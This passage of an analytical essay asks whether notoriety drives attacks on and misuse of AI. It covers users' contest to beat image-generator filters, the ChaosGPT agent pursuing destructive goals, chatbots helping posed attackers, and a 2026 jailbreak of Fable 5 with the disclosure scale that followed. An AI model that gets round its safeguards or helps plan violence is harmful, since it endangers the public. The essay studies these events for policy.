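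Real coverage is at least this selective for some attackers. US officials count more than 35,000 attacks with Anonymous Sudan's tool, including those by its customers. Krebs on Security's timeline highlights four technology companies, and few people could name the victims of most of the other attacks. CrowdStrike judged the group's motives largely by its public behaviour, most visibly its campaign against big names. A study of the other attacks might show that the group was mainly a routine business that attacked big names for publicity.

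Attackers who want credit are also more likely to appear on the list, because they announce themselves, unlike those who want data. The 2023 intrusion stayed out of the news for more than a year, and others may still be unreported. So a collection of news stories exaggerates both the share of attacks that hit famous companies and the share committed by people who like attention. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, has the same problem because it is compiled largely from press reports.

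This bias weakens any argument from the number of incidents, but it matters less for arguments from what the attackers did. Anonymous Sudan's anger at not getting credit is evidence of motive however many other attacks went unreported, and so is Hacktron's title. The cases are fairly good evidence that a famous name affects what attackers announce and how they describe it, but much weaker evidence about whether fame decides whom they attack.

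### Data that would settle it

Comparing attack rates before and after a product's launch would be a first step toward answering this question. The rates would have to be measured relative to ordinary use, because a product with ten times as many users should expect more attacks. Some data of this kind exists. According to Cloudflare's report on DDoS attacks in the third quarter of 2025, attack traffic against a sample of leading generative AI companies rose by up to 347% in September. Cloudflare noted that public concern about AI was rising at the time, but a single determined attacker can cause a one-month jump, and there was no matched group of little-known companies for comparison.

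AI companies sometimes put a new model on a public comparison site under a code name before launching it, which creates something close to a natural experiment. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in the spring of 2024. For a few weeks people could use the model without knowing whose it was, and then it became one of the most famous in the world. If the share of conversations containing attempted jailbreaks jumped when the name came out, fame would be the most likely cause, since the model had hardly changed. The test isn't clean, because hobbyists guessed the maker early on and a mysterious model attracts attention of its own. Only the site and the companies have the full records.

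Obscure AI systems are attacked too. The security company GreyNoise set up decoy servers that looked like ordinary installations of Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own machine, and recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Most came from a campaign to quietly identify which AI models were reachable. The decoys had no famous name, so much of the hostile interest in AI systems does not depend on fame. But the visitors were mostly automated scanners, which reveal little about attackers who write to journalists.

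The most useful experiment would be to set up two decoys, identical except that one carries the name of a famous AI company (with its permission) and the other an invented name. No published study seems to have tried this. If visitors broke into both equally often but mainly signed and announced their break-ins to the famous one, fame would be affecting publicity but not the choice of target. If the famous decoy drew several times as many intruders, and the extra ones mostly left their names, that would be real evidence that some people attack well-known AI products because they are well known.

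## When is the misuse of AI meant to be seen?

People also use AI products to do forbidden things to others. Most of them, such as those who send scam emails, don't want to be found out. Demonstrative misuse needs an audience, and it comes in four kinds: dares, in which people act because others have challenged them; stunts, which aim to amuse or shock; protests, which make a political point; and violent attacks committed for fame. In any of these, AI can be part of the message, so that the audience cares because a machine was involved, or only a tool. The difference matters to anyone reporting on such acts, because playing down AI's role doesn't deprive a person of the attention they wanted if they used AI only as a tool.

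### A game of beating filters

In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced them to 4chan. According to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*, users there were playing a "game" of sorts to see whether they could produce lewd and sometimes violent pictures of famous women. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) adds that for weeks the users had held daily competitions to find wording that got past the pornography filters of two image generators, Microsoft Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E.

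The players' use of AI was part of what they wanted to show. Faked nude pictures of celebrities are much older than image generators, but somebody who made one with ordinary photo-editing software would have won nothing, because the game was to get past the generator's filter.

The people who made the explicit AI images of Taylor Swift don't seem to have wanted the general public to see them. PetaPixel's *Explicit AI Images of Taylor Swift Traced Back to ‘Challenge’ on 4Chan* (2024) quotes a Graphika analyst who said that Swift wasn't the public figure this community targeted most often, though she was surely the best choice for anyone seeking headlines. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes 404 Media's finding that the same images were in a Telegram group a day before they flooded X. The two accounts name different starting points, but the images could have passed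 from 4chan to Telegram and then to X. Once the images went viral, members of the Telegram group joked that the attention might get the group shut down.

So the reward was peer reputation, which was limited because 4chan posts are anonymous. The players had competed for weeks without any press, so they would have lost little if newspapers had ignored the images. The harm to Swift did depend on the wider audience, which the players may not have been seeking.

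### Two stunts

ChaosGPT appeared in April 2023. Somebody took Auto-GPT, a program that makes a language model prompt itself step by step towards a goal, and gave it goals that included destroying humanity. A video showed it searching Google for information about nuclear weapons and saving what it found. The video drew more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme. ChaosGPT also had a Twitter account. It ran on GPT-3.5, a model far too weak to carry out the plan. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* called it a macabre or entertaining experiment, depending on one's point of view.

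ChaosGPT drew attention because it was an AI. A person who googled nuclear weapons and tweeted about them would have had no audience. ChaosGPT was also a mild case of misuse, because nobody seems to have come to any harm, and people were shocked by its stated goal of destroying humanity.

In April 2025, pranksters hacked crossing buttons in Redwood City, Menlo Park and Palo Alto so that pedestrians who pressed them heard what sounded like Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, or Elon Musk. DanvilleSanRamon described a Redwood City recording in which the fake Zuckerberg said it was normal to feel uncomfortable "as we forcefully insert AI into every facet" of people's consciousness. WDEF's *Crosswalk Buttons Hacked To Sound Like Musk, Zuckerberg* reported that the pranksters reached 12 intersections in Palo Alto, where the city switched off the voice feature.

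The voices were apparently AI-generated, according to The Independent's *Hackers insert Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg’s voices into crosswalk signals*, and some of the jokes mocked AI. A good impressionist could have recorded the same lines, so the technology mostly saved the pranksters from having to find one. Using AI to mock AI probably also made the joke neater.

Nobody knows for certain what the pranksters wanted, because they stayed anonymous. James (2025), in *‘I’m So Alone’*, wrote that they "presumably wanted to make a statement" about tech billionaires, which would make this a protest as much as a stunt. If so, the protest burdened people who had no part in the dispute. LFLegal (2025) pointed out that the pranksters had removed the spoken messages that tell blind people when to wait and when to cross.

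The prank got wide coverage, and within days somebody did the same in Seattle with the voice of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, as Language Log's *Crosswalk protest art* (2025) noted. This looks like imitation, but it could also have been the same people, or their friends, following a plan. Either way, the pranksters got attention without being credited outside their own circle. Leaving their names out of the coverage could not have deterred them, as with the users who corrupted Tay.

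### A protest on office screens

On Monday 24 February 2025, television screens at the headquarters of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development showed a fake video of President Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet, under the words "Long Live the Real King". The loop ran for about five minutes, and staff who could not turn the screens off unplugged them, according to The Record's *Screens at HUD display AI video of Donald Trump*.

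The timing suggests a motive. Axios' *Fake video of Trump kissing Musk's feet appears at HUD building* (2025) reported that Musk had demanded that federal employees list their previous week's accomplishments by the end of that same Monday or be considered to have resigned. Employees were also expecting large job cuts. One of them told Zeteo that the department's poor management of its technology had "brought a smile to my face". Staff hurried to record the screens before the video disappeared, which helped publicize it.

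AI was only a tool in the incident at HUD headquarters, where monitors showed a fake video of Trump licking Elon Musk's feet. The offence was taking over a government department's screens, and a rude cartoon would have made the same point. Whoever put the video on the screens may not have made it, since Thomson reported that it had been circulating on social media over the weekend. The fake was cruder than a good cartoonist's work in one respect, because it gave Musk two left feet, according to *HUD Headquarters TV Monitors DID Show Trump Licking Elon Musk's Feet* (Duke, 2025).

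The housing secretary, Scott Turner, vowed to fire whoever was responsible, so the culprit had good reason to stay anonymous. A protester who gives up credit to keep a job or stay out of court is seeking public attention for a grievance. Without a wish for credit, this probably doesn't count as notoriety-seeking.

### Violence and the chatbot

On 1 January 2025, a US soldier killed himself and set off an explosion in a Tesla outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, leaving seven people with minor injuries. He had consulted ChatGPT while planning it. In one note, he called the explosion a "wake up call" and wrote, "Americans only pay attention to spectacles and violence", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). VOA reported that the FBI agent in charge considered it a suicide, though one "more public and more sensational than usual". Both descriptions could be right, since he wanted people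 to listen to his views on the country's decline and also wrote about his guilt over people he had killed.

AI does not seem to have been part of his message. The reported passages of his notes deal with politics, the war in Ukraine and his dead comrades. The public learned from police six days after the explosion that he had used ChatGPT, according to MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025). Experts quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role should cause concern, but they were disputing how useful the tool was.

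The most direct evidence that an attacker was thinking about coverage comes from Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people on 17 April 2025. A court has moved the accused man's trial to June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*), so nobody has yet proved what he did or why. Prosecutors released more than 13,000 messages between him and ChatGPT. According to Orlando Weekly, he asked about two hours before the shooting how the country would react to one at the university. He also asked how many victims it usually takes to get into the media, and whether a particular number there would be enough. ClickOrlando (2026) adds that he asked why an earlier school shooting had not been on television.

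If he did it, he was using the chatbot partly as an adviser on publicity, but he asked his questions in private and nothing suggests that he wanted people to know about them. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that people research the common features of prominent shootings for many harmless reasons, such as media criticism or preventing violence. This is a fair defence of ChatGPT's answer to any one question, but it is less persuasive about the accused man, who asked his questions in sequence on the morning of the attack. The messages also contain suicidal thoughts, loneliness and far-right politics, so a wish for coverage would be one motive among several.

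The shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people on 10 February 2026, is a less clear example of misuse meant to be seen. OpenAI had banned an account belonging to the shooter in June 2025 for talk of gun violence but had not told the police, and its chief executive later apologised (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The shooter had talked with ChatGPT about mass violence for months, according to *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The motive is still unclear.

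Other people did use AI to add to the shooter's notoriety afterwards. Herberhold (2026), in *The ‘True Crime Community Stoplight Model’*, studied an online fandom devoted to mass attackers, to which the shooter probably belonged. Its members were soon sharing AI-made videos that celebrated the killings. A would-be attacker who knows that fandom can expect such admirers whatever newspapers print, although the fans rely on news reports for many of the facts.

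*The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) also covers a school stabbing in Finland, the bombing of a clinic in California and an attempted knife attack in Israel. In nearly every case, the authorities' usual monitoring could not have picked up the use of AI. Varga founded a company that sells monitoring of chatbot conversations, so he has an interest in finding such a gap, but it is hard to dispute that these people consulted chatbots in private. If they had wanted AI to be part of the message, they would have told somebody.

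Misusing AI may also bring a private reward. Mother Jones (2026) interviewed five specialists who assess threats of violence, one of whom had seen about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots. He said getting technical information gave insecure people "a feeling of power, of getting away with something". This feeling belongs under I (enjoyment) in the payoff model, and editors cannot withhold it. The same article says that social media had already made fame-seeking by attackers worse and suggests that chatbots may be amplifying the trend, but notes that only a few such attacks have taken place.

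### The pull of being first

Reporters are drawn to anything new, and a first use of AI also lets them write about what may be coming. After the Las Vegas explosion, which caused seven minor injuries, the sheriff called AI a "game-changer" and said this was the first case he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped somebody build such a device. The explosion became a story about the future of crime, and reporters could interview experts and ask a famous company for comment.

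Reporters and officials can also keep declaring firsts, because they can always narrow the category. WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026) described the Florida case as potentially one of the first known in which AI helped with a mass killing. Yet a man who carried out an attack at Windsor Castle in 2021, whom Varga mentions, had exchanged about 5,000 messages with a chatbot he treated as a partner. In the payoff model, which uses invented numbers, the fourth act of a familiar kind gets 12.5 units of attention. If AI's involvement makes it count as the first of a new kind, it gets 100, eight times as much.

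There is very little evidence that anyone has misused AI to make history with it. ChaosGPT comes closest, since its maker published it as a spectacle, but it was a news site that chose to put the word "first" in a headline about it. People do race to be the first to jailbreak a new model, mostly for standing among their peers. In the violent cases, police and reporters applied the label "first". In the Las Vegas notes, the attacker explained why he wanted a spectacle but gave AI no part in it, and the man accused in Florida reportedly asked about the number of victims and the place. Both men left so much writing that a wish to make history with AI would probably have shown up somewhere.

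This could change if someone who reads enough stories about the first attack of its kind with AI decides to carry out another. Researchers have studied how far coverage of violence inspires imitation.

### Warnings that use the same means

Some people misuse AI in public to show that companies should prevent such misuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN ran a test in which researchers posed as people planning attacks and hinted at their intentions in their requests. Eight of ten leading chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International. Only Anthropic's Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of responses. A Mother Jones reporter ran a smaller test, asking ChatGPT a question with a concealed purpose and publishing part of its detailed and rather encouraging answer.

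Three conditions distinguish these tests from the other acts better than good intentions do: whether the people affected agreed, whether the testers kept the risk small, and whether they said openly what they had done. Intentions are less useful because the writer of the Las Vegas notes also claimed to be giving a warning, as did the intruder who tampered with Amazon's coding assistant.

| Act | Consent | Limits | Disclosure |
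|---|---|---|---|
| Swift images | None from the women shown | None known | Tips shared among anonymous players |
| Crossing buttons | None from the cities or from pedestrians | Poor, because blind people lost the spoken signals | None, the pranksters stayed anonymous |
| Housing department video | None from the department | About five minutes, until staff pulled the plugs | None, nobody owned up |
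| The Center's chatbot test | Probably none from the companies, but no bystanders involved | Typed requests only | Published under the Center's own name |
| Mother Jones' test | Probably none from OpenAI, but no bystanders involved | A few typed questions | Described by the reporter in the article |

Both tests are weakest on the company's consent. Surprise has some value, because a company that knew the date of a test could prepare for it. Testers can still coordinate disclosure with the company afterward, but this works better for a bug than for a system's general tendency to help with misuse, which the company may need months to change.

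Publication can also breach the limits. Companies and parents can use the Center's figures to see which chatbots are the least safe, but so can would-be attackers. Mother Jones printed some of the reporter's wording, so readers could copy the disguise. Neither needed that much detail to prove that the safeguards had failed, though companies could have dismissed a vaguer report more easily.

The testers also want attention, and they choose their material to get it. The Center's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, highlights a chatbot's cheerful good wishes to a supposed attacker, the detail most likely to make a headline. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation was suing OpenAI over copyright, so its readers could take that into account.

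ChaosGPT meets two of the three conditions fairly easily. It involved no bystanders, and its video's description named the program and the company whose model it used. Its limits are more doubtful, because its maker ran it in a "continuous mode", in which it kept acting on its own new prompts, and relied on the model being too weak to do anything dangerous. It also measured nothing, so viewers learned only that somebody had typed in an alarming goal, which didn't help them judge how worried to be.

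## How do official reactions change the reward for a jailbreak?

A jailbreak usually leads to a patch, some credit from peers and perhaps a news story. In June 2026 the US government reacted to one by restricting the model, and Anthropic, its maker, had to switch it off for every customer worldwide. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, described this as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. The prospect of such a reaction could make publishing a jailbreak either more tempting or more frightening.

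### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Their shared underlying model is better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so only a small number of trusted organisations got it, for defensive use. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic added strong classifiers, smaller AI systems that stop the model from answering when a request or reply looks dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

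Within two days Pliny the Liberator, the best-known jailbreaker, announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots of its answers on subjects such as explosives and cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its view, Pliny had got around the model's own refusals, which is known to be possible with nearly all language models, but hadn't defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

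The two sides disagreed partly about what "jailbreak" means. In the usual sense, getting past a model's refusals is a jailbreak because refusals are one of its safeguards, even if the answers are useless to a criminal. Anthropic reserved the word for a bypass that gives real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic was also judging its own product, though it was better placed than outsiders to know which model had written which answer.

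The government's order instead began with researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who found a way to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software. Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on an unrelated call on 11 June. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether Amazon had been testing the model at the government's request.

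A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes on Friday 12 June to take the models down. A letter that followed at 5:21 p.m. barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

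Officials blamed Anthropic's response more than the jailbreak. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, gave their version on X the next day, which Tom's Hardware summarised in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way round the barrier between the consumer model and the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious, and he noted that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as one. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Fox Business's *Trump admin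 says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said officials had already warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was trivial, describing a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. After two weeks of review, the company acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said that every other model it tested could write the same code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask.

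Anthropic has the better evidence on what the jailbreak produced. But officials may have cared more that the safeguard was bypassed, since a bypass that released something harmless this time might release something worse with another request.

The jailbreak may also have prompted the order without being its main cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had lost some trust by giving access to an earlier Mythos model to about 50 more organisations than the 111 the government had approved. It was also suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute, which Sacks said had nothing to do with the order.

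The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

### Credit for a ban

Nothing in this sequence shows that a notoriety-seeker caused the suspension. Amazon's researchers told the company first and didn't publish, and Amazon would not discuss its talks with the government. Amazon's staff got some unwanted fame, and one engineer told Fortune that colleagues were joking about having "snitched".

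Pliny still got some of the credit for the suspension. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines* (2026), 0DIN, a bug-bounty company that collects jailbreaks from researchers, called Pliny's viral post the "proximate cause", arguing that it had brought the model to a regulator's attention. The post may have made officials more willing to listen to Amazon, but both Sacks and Anthropic trace the order to the private report. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) wrote on his widely read security blog that the restriction "was bypassed within days", which by then could have referred to either bypass, and a reader praised Pliny for it in the comments.

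0DIN also said it had 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 when the suspension cut its testing short, compared with 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. In its headline, 0DIN complained that a single jailbreak had received all the attention. 0DIN's business depends on people worrying about jailbreaks they haven't heard of, but its figures fit the rest of the episode, in which people's alarm had little to do with how many vulnerabilities a model had.

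In the payoff model, an official order raises A, the attention available, because a ban makes news worldwide. It also raises q, the chance that people believe the attack is real, since most people assume that a government has checked the claim. Whether the order raises the attacker's reward depends mostly on c, the attacker's share of the credit. The public can't follow which report reached which official, so credit tends to go to whoever was already famous for jailbreaks. Pliny benefited from this without claiming responsibility.

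A company's denial has mixed effects too. Anthropic's reply to Pliny gave readers good reasons to doubt the claim, which lowers q, but it also gave Pliny a second round of coverage, because SecurityWeek's story was about the dispute. If Anthropic had stayed silent, the claim would have gone unanswered while officials were deciding how worried to be.

### The draft severity scale

Companies and officials had no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. A joint framework for doing so became part of the negotiations, and at the start of July Anthropic published a draft, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores,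 called axes.

| Axis | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can already do the same | The output matches an expert's work, or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt is enough |
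| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise for special reasons but may not lower. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities.

One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and it had found the flaw when no other tool could. Capability gain would be high. If the technique found only this one flaw, breadth would be zero, and the last two scores would depend on how hard the prompt was to use and who had it. The scorer could still raise the total, because the listed reasons for doing so include a new, critical, hard-to-find weakness in widely deployed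 software.

If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner detects it. The jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it has been posted on every forum. The same finding would have given attackers more before their other tools could detect the vulnerability.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding that took Fable 5 offline would probably score CJS-0 or close to it, if Anthropic's tests are right. So would Pliny's June claim, if the answers contained only public information. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives this result, having just lost its best product for almost three weeks over a jailbreak. But the principle is reasonable, since a criminal gains nothing from a jailbreak that only produces information any search engine would find.

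### A higher score for going public

The scale should reduce the reward for baseless claims, because a short, official-sounding rating like "CJS-0" gives a reporter a reason to skip the story without having to understand the claim.

For a jailbreak that gives real help, the scale has the awkward side effect of scoring public disclosure higher than confidential reporting. If one person reports a jailbreak in confidence and another posts the same one on X, the first gets zero for discoverability and the second gets the full score. The other three axes are identical, so the second person's total is higher and may reach a higher level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

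Scoring public jailbreaks higher makes sense as a measure of danger, because more criminals can use them. But the score is a poor basis for a prize, because it gives anyone who wants the highest number a reason to publish. Website defacers had something similar in Zone-H's "special" mark.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scale from 0 to 10 for ranking jailbreak tactics. Breadth across companies and models appears to make up 40% of the score, with 30% each for flexibility across subjects and for how dangerous the output is. The score doesn't depend on whether the tactic is public, so a researcher who reports privately loses no points.

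Whether Anthropic's scale becomes a scoreboard also depends on who assigns the scores. Jailbreakers could claim CJS-4 ratings for their own work, and companies would dispute them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale but note that developers like to advertise how well they did in outside tests, which gives them a reason to understate what testers find. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, does such testing for a living, and developers have contested its severity ratings. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) warns that a scale owned by the companies it grades will struggle to win trust. An attention-seeker could then present a low score as a cover-up, so the score would increase the reward for the jailbreak instead of reducing it.

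The same article compares the scale with CVSS, which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave organisations a common way to describe severity, but they often fixed whatever had the highest number, although CVSS doesn't measure whether criminals are using a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on it. If officials used CJS levels in this way, say by considering a ban only at CJS-3 and above, ordinary jailbreaks would have no chance of provoking a ban, but ambitious jailbreakers would know what level to aim for.

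### A jailbreak kept back

In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but decided not to release it, citing fear of "more model bans". This is the most direct sign so far of how a strong official reaction affects someone who likes to publish jailbreaks, and the reaction seems to have made Pliny more careful.

Withholding the jailbreak fits what Pliny wants. Someone who believes that companies restrict AI too much would regard a government ban as a worse restriction, so the June order gave Pliny a reason to hold back, which a patch never did. Pliny also lost little credit by withholding the jailbreak, because the claim itself was public. Nobody outside can test an unpublished jailbreak, and the company can't easily block it or prove that it doesn't work. Pliny still seems to have wanted the recognition, since anyone who feared only a ban could have said nothing.

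The same reaction could push another person the other way, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a jailbreak post normally brings 100 units of attention, a ban would bring 1,000 more, and any one post has a 2% chance of causing a ban. That chance adds 20 units on average for a poster who expects all the credit for the ban, but only 4 for one who expects a fifth of it. If both use the model themselves, and would mind losing it as much as they would enjoy 300 units of attention, the risk of losing it subtracts 6 units for each. The possibility of a ban therefore makes posting more attractive to the first person and slightly less attractive to the second.

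A poster who wants the model gone would not count a ban as a loss. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees wanted to show that a company had lost control of its models, and someone with that motive might welcome a ban as proof. A competitor or a hostile government might also welcome one, and neither would need credit for the jailbreak.

People with complaints also learned from the episode that a crisis gets results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast two of Anthropic's programmes for reporting jailbreaks. The one for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons forbids participants to disclose anything without permission, while the newer one, for hacking with Fable 5, is open to anyone and allows publication after coordination with the company. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since jailbreaks of the first kind are no less dangerous. A researcher who has spent months trying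 to get a company to answer emails could reasonably conclude that an alarming headline would be more effective.

But a ban is more likely for some products than others. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same threat as Mythos, and that any future model at its level would have to go through the government first. OpenAI soon received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Strong official reactions therefore focus on the most capable models, which are usually also the most famous, so attention-seekers have one more reason to target them. But if the public can't use those models in their first weeks, hobbyists can't jailbreak them while the press is paying attention.

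There are no counts of jailbreak posts before and after June 2026 to show which effect is larger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that many jailbreakers still published on X, partly because the official channels demanded silence, so Pliny's caution had not become widespread. Most hobbyists would presumably miss a banned model, so the fear of a ban probably deters more people than the prospect of causing one attracts. But one person who wants the headline, or wants the model gone, can publish a jailbreak that everyone else who found it has kept private.

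## Has withholding publicity reduced harmful acts in other fields?

Journalists, broadcasters and transport officials have all tried to deny attention to harmful acts. Their results are hard to compare because coverage can encourage an act both by promising fame to people who want it and by giving people an idea or a method to copy. Withholding a perpetrator's name might discourage a fame-seeker, but it makes no difference to somebody copying the method. The strongest evidence comes from suicide reporting, where copying matters far more than fame.

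### Suicide reporting

In the mid-1980s a growing number of people killed themselves, or tried to, on Vienna's underground railway, and the city's newspapers covered the deaths dramatically. In 1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention asked editors to keep such stories short and off the front page, and to leave out photographs and details of the method. Most papers complied. The psychiatrists Elmar Etzersdorfer and Gernot Sonneck found that suicides and attempts on the underground fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year and stayed low afterwards.

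The numbers were small, and a sudden rise often reverses by itself, though the figure doesn't usually stay down for years. People might also have switched to another method. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck checked for this in 2007 by counting all suicides in Austria. They estimated about 81 fewer a year after the guidelines, roughly 4% of the total, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 149. The fall was largest in regions where newspapers had cooperated most, which a nationwide cause such as a better economy would not easily explain.

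In a 2020 paper in the medical journal BMJ, Niederkrotenthaler and other researchers pooled earlier studies and found that suicides rose by an average of 13% in the weeks after the press reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports described the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. The researchers found no clear effect from reports about suicide in general.

*Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* fitted an epidemic-style model to deaths and crisis-line calls in the weeks after the actor Robin Williams died by suicide in 2014. It estimated that the memory of people who had died by suicide became about three times as likely to push someone already considering suicide to act, and more than a thousand times as likely to start other people thinking about it. These estimates depend on the model being roughly right.

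The Austrian guidelines on reporting suicides appear to have worked by removing vivid examples and instructions from news coverage. They are good evidence that editors can reduce harm by agreement, without a law. But they provide little evidence of how people who want to be famous respond when the press denies them publicity, because few people think those who died were trying to get into the newspapers.

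### Do mass killings spread through the news?

Some mass shooters have said explicitly that they wanted fame. In *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else*, the criminologists Lankford and Madfis cite 24 clear examples from Lankford's earlier work, including a man who wrote in his suicide note that he was going to be famous. Fame-seekers killed and wounded more than twice as many people, on average, as other active shooters. Lankford and Madfis attribute this to the extra coverage that a higher toll brings. But reporters and police also search more thoroughly through the papers of someone who has killed many people, so they are more likely to find a remark about fame.

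If coverage encourages further attacks, attacks should bunch together in time. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, tested this on 232 American mass killings (four or more people killed, by any means) from 2006 to 2013 and on 188 school shootings from 1998 to 2013. In their model, the expected number of killings on a given day is

N = N₀ + n × (the sum, over all earlier killings, of e^(−t/T) / T)

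N₀ is the background rate, t is the number of days since each earlier killing, n is the number of further killings that one killing inspires, and T is the average number of days before an inspired killing happens. The paper counts in whole days, which changes the arithmetic slightly. The best fit was an n of 0.30 for mass killings with guns and 0.22 for school shootings, with a T of 13 days for both.

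For all mass killings together, n was 0.28. That means about 0.11 extra mass killings in the week after each one, an increase of roughly a fifth over the average of 0.56 a week.

Towers and colleagues did not measure news coverage. They suspected that it spread the killings because those that clustered in time did not cluster in place, as they would if people were reacting to local events. They also found no significant contagion among shootings with three or fewer deaths, which they thought might be too common to cause a sensation. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the contagion estimate for the smaller shootings was 0.28, the same as for the larger ones, but with a wider margin of error. The data therefore don't show that contagion differs between large and small shootings.

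Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, disputed the result using the same 232 killings. They compared the real dates with 500 simulated sets of random dates and found no short-term contagion, though they thought longer-term copying might exist. Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that the test was not sensitive enough. Lankford and Tomek relied mainly on the share of killings that came within 14 days of the one before. Random dates predict 69% and the contagion model predicts 71%, so the real figure of 71% fits either. The contagion model differs from random dates in predicting more killings in the first few days after a killing and fewer in the days that follow.

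Towers and her colleagues then tested both models on 102 killings that had happened since 2013, and the contagion model again fitted better. Although they were judging their own model, the test was fair because the data didn't exist when they built it. Their argument is probably the stronger one in this exchange, but their result shows only that killings cluster. Outside forces such as the economy could also cause clusters, as the criminologist James Alan Fox told The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence.

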